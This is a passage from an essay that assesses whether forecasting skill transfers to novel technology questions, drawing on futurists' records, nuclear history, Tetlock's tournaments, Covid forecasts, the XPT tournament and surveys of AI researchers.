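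The same paper describes a successful forecast about chess computers. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best programs since 1965 and extended the line, which reached the rating of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. He lost to IBM's Deep Blue that year. They were forecasting only two years ahead, but earlier experts who had no trend to extend had done much worse. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

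The forecaster of 1400 had no trend this clear to extend.

### What happened to bolder predictions

Some forecasters have tried to see further than existing trends. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to score people who thought seriously about future technology but weren't famous for having been right. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and paid the consultancy Arb Research to find predictions in their nonfiction. Arb marked each one right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated how far it went beyond the conventional wisdom of its time. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives these results for horizons of 30 years or more, leaving out the ambiguous cases:

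| Writer | All predictions | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 right (44%) | 10 of 21 right (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 right (47%) | 14 of 24 right (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 right (32%) | 1 of 17 right (6%) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on the screens of their phones. But he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road.

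Asimov did better than Heinlein on difficult predictions, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in his favour only about once in 200 tries. This suggests that some people are better than others at forecasting technology, which would have to be true for skill to carry over from coups and elections. It's only a hint, because the two men made different predictions and Arb's scorers judged the difficulty after they knew the outcomes. All three writers had scientific or engineering training, so training alone doesn't explain why Heinlein did so badly.

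Karnofsky considers the overall record respectable for casual guesses. The programmer Dan Luu disagrees. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarizes his own review of futurists as finding their record "overall quite bad". Luu found that people who relied on one big idea, such as the supreme importance of Moore's law, generally did poorly, even if the idea was correct. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extrapolating the growth of computing, may be an example. Karnofsky reports that Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true about as often as false, but that in his predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

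Luu also found that poor predictors rarely examined their past mistakes. People who forecast elections and coups get regular practice at examining theirs, which is one way their skill might carry over to technology. But Luu described futurists' methods and did not test whether people with good political records forecast technology better.

### Nuclear energy, where there was no trend

Nuclear energy is the best-known case of a new technology that forecasters could not have predicted by extrapolation. For most of history they could not have predicted it at all, because physicists discovered radioactivity only in 1896. *Welcome to the Future* observes that a nuclear reactor would have baffled Galileo, and describes how Clarke separated inventions that people had long expected, such as flying machines, from those nobody had imagined, such as X-rays.

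By 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had shown that radioactive atoms contain far more energy than any fuel. Soddy wrote a popular book about what people might do with this energy, and H. G. Wells drew on it for his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. In the novel, a scientist learns to release the energy in 1933, engines that run on it come into use in 1953, and countries destroy one another's cities with "atomic bombs". The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in 1954, so the date of Wells's engines easily passes the 30% rule.

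In September 1933, Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". He was the world's leading nuclear physicist and had good reasons. His laboratory had split atoms by firing protons at them. Protons and nuclei both have a positive charge and repel each other, and almost all the protons missed. Each hit released much more energy than the proton carried, but with so few hits the process used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford was right about this method, which has never become a source of power.

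The physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from Germany, read a report of the speech in London. As he later told the story, he was crossing a street when he thought of using neutrons, which have no charge and can enter a nucleus easily. If each atom split by a neutron released two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, then four, then eight. About 80 doublings would be enough to split a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 but did not know which element would work, and his favourite candidate, beryllium, was wrong. By December 1938 he was ready to give up the patent. That month, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Enrico Fermi, another leading nuclear physicist, still thought a chain reaction unlikely, and told a colleague who asked for a number that the chance was 10%. Fermi's team produced a chain reaction in December 1942.

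Subject knowledge was clearly necessary for Szilard's idea, since nobody could have had it without knowing about neutrons. But it wasn't enough. Rutherford knew more than Szilard did, and the neutron had been discovered in his own laboratory the year before. Rutherford and Soddy had done the same early experiments and came to opposite views about nuclear power. What Szilard added was a different question. Rutherford asked whether the known method could produce power, and Szilard asked what would have to be true for any method to do so. (Popper's argument that we can't predict future knowledge without already having it fits Szilard well, because his forecast was half of the invention.)

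Luck mattered too. In 1933 nobody knew whether any element would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Uranium releases between two and three on average each time an atom splits. If it had released only one, Rutherford's remark would look sensible and few people would have heard of Szilard's patent. Wells was lucky with his dates, since he could not have worked out from what was known in 1914 when the discovery would come. The bombs he imagined worked by a different process from real ones and kept exploding for weeks.

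General judgement is harder to assess, and the scoring studies can't help because they are based on documents and seldom include the same person's forecasts on both familiar and novel questions. They therefore provide evidence mainly on claim (a), and little on whether a skilled political forecaster would have done no better than other people (b), or worse (c).

We at least have some political forecasts from Szilard and Wells. Szilard left Berlin by train in the spring of 1933, and recalled that the next day the Nazis stopped the same train and questioned the passengers. He also said he had planned to leave Europe a year before the next war, and he moved to the United States about twenty months before it began. Wells wrote in 1914 that the war then starting would end war. In 1933 he predicted that another would break out over Danzig in January 1940, only four months later than it did.

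Szilard's record fits the idea that good judgement carries over, but that record depends on his own recollections, which we know about because his physics made him famous. Wells was right about nuclear power and nearly right about Danzig, but in 1901 he wrote that he couldn't imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking.

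## Tournaments on politics and economics

Organisers score every answer in a forecasting tournament, so luck and selective memory matter much less than in the records of Szilard and Wells. Nearly all the questions are about familiar things like elections, treaties and prices, so tournaments can't directly measure r, the correlation between skill on familiar and on novel questions. But they can show how large and lasting forecasting skill is, and how it changes with longer horizons, different subjects and rare events.

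### Tetlock's experts

Zucker writes in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* that *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the study that made Tetlock famous, covered some 82,000 predictions by 284 economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts, and that these predictions barely beat chance. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give a milder summary in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, and complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. On changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, the experts had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of base rates, but the study did not show that they were no better than dart-throwing chimps. Most of the questions had horizons of one, three or five years, and accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, at a rate that depended on the region, the period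 and the type of event.

Experts also struggled to forecast events in their own fields better than people from other fields did. This weakens the case for replacing forecasters with domain experts, at least on familiar questions. It doesn't show that knowledge is useless, since the outsiders were also highly educated professionals who followed world affairs.

### The size of the superforecasters' advantage

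IARPA's tournament of 2011–2015 gave several research groups the same questions. The questions covered several subjects, with horizons from a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). One was whether Serbia would officially become an EU candidate by the end of 2011. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, analysed the 303 yes-or-no questions that Tetlock's Good Judgment Project answered over the four years. On these, 9,480 people made 694,442 forecasts, between 1 and 549 days before each question closed.

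Many of these people answered only a few questions, but others answered enough to separate skill from luck. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 participants who made over 150,000 forecasts of 199 events in the first two years, or about 200 per participant.

The project won easily. Slate Star Codex reports that the project's final answers were 30% better than those of CIA analysts with access to classified information. That figure is for combined forecasts, so it doesn't measure any one person's skill. Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from selecting superforecasters at 25–40%, compared with 8–12% for training people in forecasting. If ordinary forecasters had a Brier score of 0.20, a 25–40% gain would put superforecasters at 0.12–0.15, where lower is better. Tetlock and colleagues note that both estimates come from short-range questions.

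The superforecasters' advantage also lasted. Across all the project's forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and about 70% of the first year's superforecasters remained superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters did not regress toward the mean in either of the following two years.

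This is more persistence than the correlation alone can explain. If scores followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.65 from year to year, only about 27% of the people in the top 2% one year would be there again the next. The project probably raised that share by putting its best forecasters together in elite teams, which gave them better conditions than everyone else. Some of the superforecasters' later success is therefore due to the teams they worked in.

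General habits mattered a great deal. Kokotajlo describes a statistical model that predicts accuracy from traits such as open-mindedness, training, teamwork, time spent deliberating, and how often forecasters updated. Its predictions had a multiple correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, making it about as good a predictor as a forecaster's score from the previous year. Martin cites a review that ranks past accuracy as the best predictor and measures of expertise, such as knowledge tests, as the worst. None of the habits in the model Kokotajlo describes is specific to politics, which is a reason to expect some transfer to other subjects.

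### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years later

Tetlock had also asked a few of his experts to forecast much further ahead. In 1988 and 1997 he asked how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked how likely particular borders were to change over the same periods, including through successful secessions. Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts after the last ones came due in 2022.

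The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, since nobody could be expected to name the American president 25 years ahead. The nuclear questions covered only plausible candidates, 21 in each year, and left out countries like Iceland that were clearly unlikely to build a bomb. Three of the candidates became declared nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The border questions covered 40 possible changes, and nine happened within 25 years.

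Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear experts. Of the 34 in 1997, eleven were experts on nuclear weapons and nine on border disputes. Tetlock and colleagues describe the non-experts as well-educated generalists. Here are the average Brier scores (lower is better):

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
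| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Always the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders** | | | |
| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Everyone's scores get worse with time, partly because more happens in 25 years than in five. Comparing the forecasts with the base rate is more informative. It is also a hard test, because these base rates are frequencies that Tetlock and colleagues calculated afterwards. On borders, the forecasters' error was a third smaller than the base rate's at five years but only about 12% smaller at 25. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was still half the base rate's at 25 years.

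The nuclear experts were better than non-experts at telling which countries would become nuclear powers. On the 25-year questions, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. In 1997 one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea's first test came nine years later. The border experts had no such advantage. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 37% to the changes that happened, compared with 41% for non-experts.

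Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts did better on nuclear weapons because building a bomb depends on well-understood science, while nobody has equally good principles for predicting when a state will break up. This fits the earlier suggestion that expert knowledge will help most on technical questions about AI and least on political ones.

The evidence is thin, though. The experts' success depends on three events, and Pakistan's tests alone count five times because they settled questions asked in both years and over several time horizons. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero.

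Many forecasters also misjudged how risk accumulates. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance is 1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25. Forecasters whose first estimate was 10% or more mostly raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this formula requires, although the nuclear experts came closest to it. The tournaments of 2011–2015 gave people almost no practice at this because the forecasts covered such short periods.

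### Sceptics and moderate optimists

Tetlock and colleagues describe two schools of thought about long-range prediction. *Radical sceptics* think small accidents change the course of history so much that forecasting more than a few years ahead is futile, and that anyone who seems good at it has been lucky. *Moderate meliorists*, who are cautious optimists, expect forecasts to become less accurate the further ahead they look, but faster on some subjects than on others.

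The optimists can cite the nuclear results, and the sceptics the border results. The sceptics can also object to the choice of subjects, and Tetlock and colleagues agree that they biased the test by asking easy questions about a calm period of history. They think both schools have so many ways to explain away bad results that neither can currently lose the argument, and they want each to predict the results of future studies. Sceptics might predict that experts' advantage beyond five years will be zero, give or take 0.1 standard deviations. Optimists might predict 0.20, give or take 0.15. The nuclear experts' advantage was 0.40, which would astonish the sceptics and mildly surprise the optimists. But Tetlock and colleagues suggested these predictions after they had the results, and the border experts' advantage was about zero.

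The results weigh against the most sweeping scepticism. They are weaker evidence about the forecaster of 1400, because several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, and the forecasters knew what a country has to do to get them. These were familiar questions with unusually long horizons. Tetlock and colleagues also extended their curves beyond 25 years. Soon after the 50-year mark, forecasters would do no better on borders than someone who always says 50%, while the nuclear experts would still be ahead after a century. With only three horizons to fit, these curves are little more than guesses, and the forecaster of 1400 had to look ahead four times as far as the longest horizon.

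### Whether the same people lead on every subject

Superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions on many topics, which is encouraging. But the project selected them for their average score on a similar mix of questions, so they were bound to score well overall. Someone who was superb on elections and mediocre on economics could have remained a superforecaster.

A better measure would be the correlation between people's scores on politics and their scores on economics or science. The figure of 0.65 instead comes from comparing two years of mixed questions. No well-known estimate of the correlation between subjects exists, although the project should have enough data to produce one, at least for politics and economics.

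Because luck affects every score, a low observed correlation between subjects would be compatible with a good deal of transfer. Suppose people's scores have a correlation of only 0.65 with their own scores a year later. Their scores on two subjects that required exactly the same skill would then also have a correlation of about 0.65, given as many questions on each. If the true correlation in skill were 0.5, we would observe only about 0.33.

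Laboratory tests offer some indirect evidence. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave superforecasters tests of consistency, discrimination and coherence (whether a person's judgments fit together logically). The superforecasters matched or beat less accurate forecasters and students with no forecasting experience. This shows that their judgment is good on other tasks, but it does not show how well they would forecast other subjects.

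Skill at forecasting may also be separate from skill at thinking of what to forecast, and the forecaster of 1400 would have needed both. Tetlock (2015) said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that nobody knows how strongly the two skills are correlated. He thought some people have both, but not many. His example of someone good at thinking of questions was the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman, who has no proven record as a forecaster.

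### Emissions, rockets and supercomputers

A more recent tournament went well beyond politics. Around the end of 2022, Metaculus asked its public and a small group of its professional forecasters, drawn from the most accurate 2% of its users, to predict 30 global statistics for dates between 2023 and 2122. In 2026 an informal scorecard, compiled with the help of AI models, compared the first two dates with the outcomes. These are the median forecasts for some of the clearest cases:

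| Quantity | Professionals | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ emissions, 2023 (billion tonnes) | 37.7 | 36.4 | 37.4 |
| CO₂ emissions, 2025 | 38.1 | 36.2 | 38.1 (projected) |
| Objects launched into space, 2023 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,903 |
| Objects launched into space, 2025 | 4,300 | 4,000 | 4,510 |
| Fastest supercomputer, 2023 (10¹⁸ operations per second) | 1.5 | 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Fastest supercomputer, 2025 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
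| Computation used in the largest AI training run, 2025 (10²⁵ operations) | 2.9 | 6.6 | about 50 |

The professionals came closer than the public on emissions and launches in both years, so a good record seems to have carried over to questions about energy and space. But neither group did well on supercomputers. The public came closer on AI training, though its forecast was still too low by a factor of more than seven, compared with about 17 for the professionals.

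This fits claim (c), since the proven forecasters did worse on the most novel subject. However, it's one question, and the difference between the two groups was small compared with how far both were from the truth. Both groups made the opposite mistake on supercomputers, expecting much faster growth than occurred, so a general habit of expecting things to stay the same can't explain both mistakes.

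The scorecard isn't a proper test of skill. It compares medians with outcomes and doesn't account for how uncertain the forecasters were. Some of the outcomes also come from slightly different statistics than the ones Metaculus asked about. Official projections of emissions were already accurate, so a forecaster could have done well by copying them.

### Covid in early 2020

The pandemic tested proven forecasters in conditions closer to the thought experiment, because a rare and enormous change arrived within the short horizons they were used to. On 28 January 2020, Good Judgment Open asked the public to forecast the World Health Organization's case count on 20 March (*How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported*, 2020). The latest count at the time was 2,798. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, put the same question to its superforecasters.

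- **Early February:** The superforecasters predicted between 100,000 and 200,000 cases, as TIME reported.
- **20 February:** They gave only a 3% chance to more than 200,000. The Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid* adds that two weeks later they saw no reason to change this.
- **Early March:** Their probability for 100,000–200,000 peaked at 96%.
- **13 March:** Two days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, they were at 86% for that range and 13% for more than 200,000, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020).
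- **19 March:** The question closed at "More than 200,000".

The first forecast implied a large increase, to at least 35 times as many cases as in late January. It was nearly right, since the count passed the upper limit only about a day before the deadline, but it gave too high a probability to the count staying below that limit.

By 13 March the superforecasters had figures that should have worried them more. The count on 12 March was 125,288, up about 7,000, or 5.9%, from the day before. The previous day's rise was only 5,000, so growth was speeding up. Eurasia Group calculated that at the current rate the total would reach around 190,000 by 20 March. Continued growth of 5.9% a day would have taken it to about 198,000. A forecaster who thought in percentages would have put the chance of passing 200,000 at around 50% or higher, well above 13%.

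They were also slow to predict the economic downturn. In early February the superforecasters gave a 78% chance that the euro area would have no quarter of negative growth through the end of 2020. By 6 March, according to another issue of Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), they had lowered this to 51%, with a 37% chance of one such quarter and a 10% chance of two. The euro area's economy shrank sharply in each of the first two quarters.

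In both cases, the superforecasters moved in the right direction but too slowly. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) defends them by arguing that the pandemic was very hard to predict and that the best institutions missed it. This is a reasonable defence of the 20 February forecast, since events that a good forecaster gives a 3% chance will sometimes happen, but a weaker defence of the 13 March one, when the evidence was public and interpreting it took only simple arithmetic.

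Claim (c) requires that other people did better, and there is little sign of that. In Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China* (2020), the public forecasters' final median for 2 March was 7,847, and the answer was 9,171. Epidemiologists surveyed between February and May had a mixed record on weekly case numbers, and some did worse than a naive forecast. Question writers also underestimated the pandemic. The highest answer to Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), a question from 21 February about deaths by 1 June, had a threshold of 5,500, which deaths passed by 15 March.

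Zucker prefers the example of Kelsey Piper, a journalist who warned in early February that the death toll could reach the tens of thousands. She foresaw more than most people did, but she gave no probability, and Zucker chose her as an example only after the pandemic had begun.

### Whether expecting no change helped

Zucker calls the assumption that "nothing ever happens" a reasonable default for most questions on most days, but a bad one when there is no precedent. The scores from Tetlock's long-range study largely support the first claim. For questions about nuclear weapons, always predicting no change scored as well as the experts at five years and better than the non-experts. At longer horizons it scored worse than both groups, because they identified some of the exceptions.

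The tournaments of 2011–2015 also rewarded more than caution. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues explain that the Good Judgment Project won by moving its probabilities faster than its rivals, towards 0 for things that didn't happen and towards 1 for things that did. Forecasters who trusted only base rates could not have made the moves towards 1, which counts against (c).

Whether scepticism about rare events improves a forecaster's score depends on how often those events happen. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives 3% to every rare event will beat one who gives 10% if fewer than 6.5% of them occur, and lose if more do. One pandemic isn't enough evidence to show which side of 6.5% the true figure is on. Nor is the Brexit referendum, just before which superforecasters put the chance of a vote to leave at 23%.

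Tetlock and colleagues found a clearer example of the danger in forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave a nuclear war within ten years an average chance of 5%, compared with 13% from the other forecasters. There was no war, so the experts scored better. If there had been one, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues call this a logical truth, since whoever dismisses a risk most firmly will score worst if it happens. But they also ask whether top forecasters have adapted to a world of routine outcomes, which would make them more likely than others to miss an extreme one. If so, (c) would be true of extreme events, but 25 years without a nuclear war can't show whether it is.

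## Forecasts of AI by superforecasters and domain experts since 2022

AI offers a better test than nuclear war, because enough has happened since 2022 to check some of the forecasts. Superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions about AI in XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risks. Comparing their accuracy on the questions that have resolved is the most direct test so far of claims (b) and (c), that skilled forecasters do no better than other people on novel questions, or do worse.

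### Who took part in XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Some of the experts worked on AI, others on nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. The tournament had 59 questions, many covering several dates. Participants discussed them in teams, but few changed their minds about the largest risks.

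The organisers could reward accuracy on questions due within a few years, but not on questions about 2100. For long-range questions they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe but expects the experts' median to be 12%. Her best chance of earning the reward is to predict 12% for the experts, and the reward doesn't depend on whether a catastrophe happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. That is weak evidence for the lower probabilities, since someone can know what a group believes without knowing whether it is right.

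All the forecasts were final by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The experts were a less reliable sample than the superforecasters. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a community where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about the risks of AI as the experts he met, but he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

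Only five to nine AI experts answered the questions about when advanced AI would arrive, and medians from so few people can be very unstable. In the tournament, five AI experts gave a median chance of 25% that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in a later survey, their median was 5%. The superforecasters' median only rose from 2.75% to 3%, although more than twice as many of them answered the second time.

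### AI results that both groups thought unlikely

*What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the short-range forecasts with what happened. Three of the AI questions were about scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, along with two forecasts of other kinds.

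| Forecast | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | happened |
| Chance of the MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | happened |
| Chance of the QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | happened |
| Chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | happened in July 2025 |
| *Average of these four* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* | |
| Cost of the largest training run by 2024 | $35 million | about $65 million | at least $63 million |
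| Year of a single AI that passes a Turing test and three other tests | 2060 | 2046 | not settled |

The domain experts did better than the superforecasters on all four results, but neither group did well. If we treat each result as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, while someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The comparison with 0.25 is a little unfair, because a careful forecaster has to spread her probability over all the possible test scores.

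How strongly these results favour the experts depends on whether the four are independent. If they were, we could multiply each group's probabilities together, which gives about 3 in 100,000 for the superforecasters and about 2 in 1,000 for the experts. The results would then be about 65 times as likely if the experts' forecasts were right. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all four. If we count them as a single result and use each group's average probability, the ratio is only about 2.5. The true ratio is probably nearer to 2.5, which is some evidence for the experts but wouldn't persuade anyone who started out with much more confidence in superforecasters.

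The $63 million is a leaked estimate of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. That amount was already well above the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024 and almost equal to the experts'. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, in which case the experts' forecast was also too low.

The last row gives forecasts of when a single AI system will be able to survive two hours of hostile questioning, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in no more than 100 hours of play. People often quote it as if it were only about passing a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it. Astral Codex Ten does this, and gives the experts' date as 2045. The superforecasters gave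 a 5% chance that a system would meet all four conditions before 2035, and the experts gave a 5% chance that one would before 2029, so a system that met them in 2028 would surprise both groups.

### Accuracy on every resolved question

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of XPT's 172 questions, counting each date separately. Besides AI, the 38 covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Across all of them, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

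The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI, but they offset this by being more accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

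In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The two groups of experts were mostly different people, but perhaps people who devote their careers to a technology tend to expect a lot from it. If so, the AI experts may have forecast better because they were optimistic about their own field and it happened to advance quickly, not because they understood it better.

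This overall tie fits claim (b) if the "other people" are domain experts, but not if they are the public. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So something about superforecasters did carry over to XPT's questions, although the comparison covers all 38 questions, not only the novel ones.

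On the AI questions alone, the result looks more like (c). But superforecasters have better forecasting records than AI experts and know less about AI, and either difference could explain their low forecasts. To estimate r, the correlation between skill on familiar questions and skill on novel ones, we would want to compare superforecasters with people who know equally little about AI but have ordinary records. The closest group in the XPT was the public, who probably followed AI even less.

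Individually, neither the superforecasters nor the experts beat an algorithm that always predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Predicting no change worked well because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, but it would have been very inaccurate on AI tests. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was enough to match the algorithm that extended the trend but not clearly to beat it.

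The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. The short-range scores therefore support neither the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.4% chance of human extinction through AI nor the domain experts' estimate of 3%. Accuracy may still be relevant to judging the risks. The scores came from only 38 questions, several of them about the same trend, so they contain a lot of luck, which would hide a modest correlation.

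### Other skilled forecasters expected more

Other forecasters with good records seemed to expect general AI sooner than XPT's superforecasters did. On the day the tournament closed in 2022, the Metaculus forecast, which gives more weight to people who have been right before, was 2028 for a weak form of general AI and 2040 for a strong form. Hadshar places XPT's four-part question between the two in difficulty, and the superforecasters' forecast for it was 2060. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an outstanding record, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. XPT's superforecasters had given 1%, although their question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would have declared by then that AGI existed, and Samotsvety made its forecast after seeing ChatGPT.

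Forecasters with excellent records disagreed by decades about AI. If a good record on familiar questions caused people to underestimate AI, we would expect all of them to have underestimated it. Alexander suggests that Metaculus attracts rationalists who already worry about AI. Both groups may therefore have been following their communities, and their records may have made little difference, which would fit (b) better than (c).

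Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 closed yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points on AI questions, an advantage about 70% as large. This is roughly what we would see if a good part of forecasting skill, but not all of it, carried over to AI, though the AI questions may also have been harder.

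Metaculus found a Brier score of 0.207 on its AI questions and objected to a claim that this was close to chance. The score is slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. A review of one Metaculus tournament on AI progress, published by Coefficient Giving, found no general tendency to expect too much or too little progress, and no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than forecasts less than a year ahead.

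However, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* adds that when these forecasters overestimated an outcome, it fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th. A calibrated forecaster would see four times as many outcomes between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. So although these forecasters had no bias on average, they were quite overconfident.

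Long-range forecasts on Metaculus have been erratic. The median date for the easier form of general AI started at 2055 and fell by about 20 years after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years "for approximately no reason", in Alexander's words, and fell steeply again in April 2022, when Google described a larger language model called PaLM. PaLM mostly confirmed that bigger systems keep improving, which many forecasters already believed. Forecasters can make up for a poor starting estimate by updating, as suggested earlier, only if they can recognise strong evidence. The Metaculus forecasters seem to have reacted heavily to weak evidence, and at least once to have changed their estimates without any new evidence.

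### What AI researchers predicted in 2016 and 2022

The XPT had few AI experts, but much larger groups of AI researchers have made forecasts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed 352 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. She asked them when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel.

Alexander checked the results in 2023 and found them "mind-boggling". By his count, the median researcher had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. The researchers had expected AI to write a good school history essay in 2023, and he thinks it did so that year. Only one result fell outside the range they were 90% sure of. They had been confident that AI would have beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds by then.

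*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, an analysis by a researcher at Rethink Priorities, gives the surveyed researchers a Brier score of 0.21. Its author judged that 10 milestones had happened by February 2023, while the surveyed researchers had expected about nine. Their score would have been worse if they had put every milestone 1.5 times as far away (0.26) or 1.5 times closer (0.29). Randomly shuffling the dates among the milestones gave a score of 0.31, so they had some idea of which ones would come first.

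The researchers did only slightly better than someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, which would have scored 0.215 (0.3125 × 0.6875). Nobody in 2016 could have known that 10 of the 32 milestones, or about 31%, would arrive. But a forecaster who guessed about a third would have done as well as the researchers without knowing anything about AI.

The score also depends on debatable judgements. Alexander disputed several of them in the comments, and the author changed two, including whether AI had beaten the best StarCraft players. They still disagreed about the school essay. The author calculated that counting an essay by a newer chatbot would bring the score to 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 for always giving the new base rate of 11 in 32. Other choices unfairly worsened the researchers' score. Grace had asked when a leading laboratory *could* reach a milestone within a year if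 it tried. The author counted only what laboratories had publicly done, and quite likely no major laboratory was trying to win at Angry Birds.

A second survey changed Alexander's mind. In the summer of 2022, Grace put the same questions to a new group of researchers, only about 6% of whom had answered before. By the time Alexander checked, nine milestones had happened, all sooner than the group's median forecast. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. They expected AI to win at poker in 2027, though it had already beaten champions in 2019. Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT met five more milestones three months after the survey, when the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. Across the whole list, the correlation between the expected order and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

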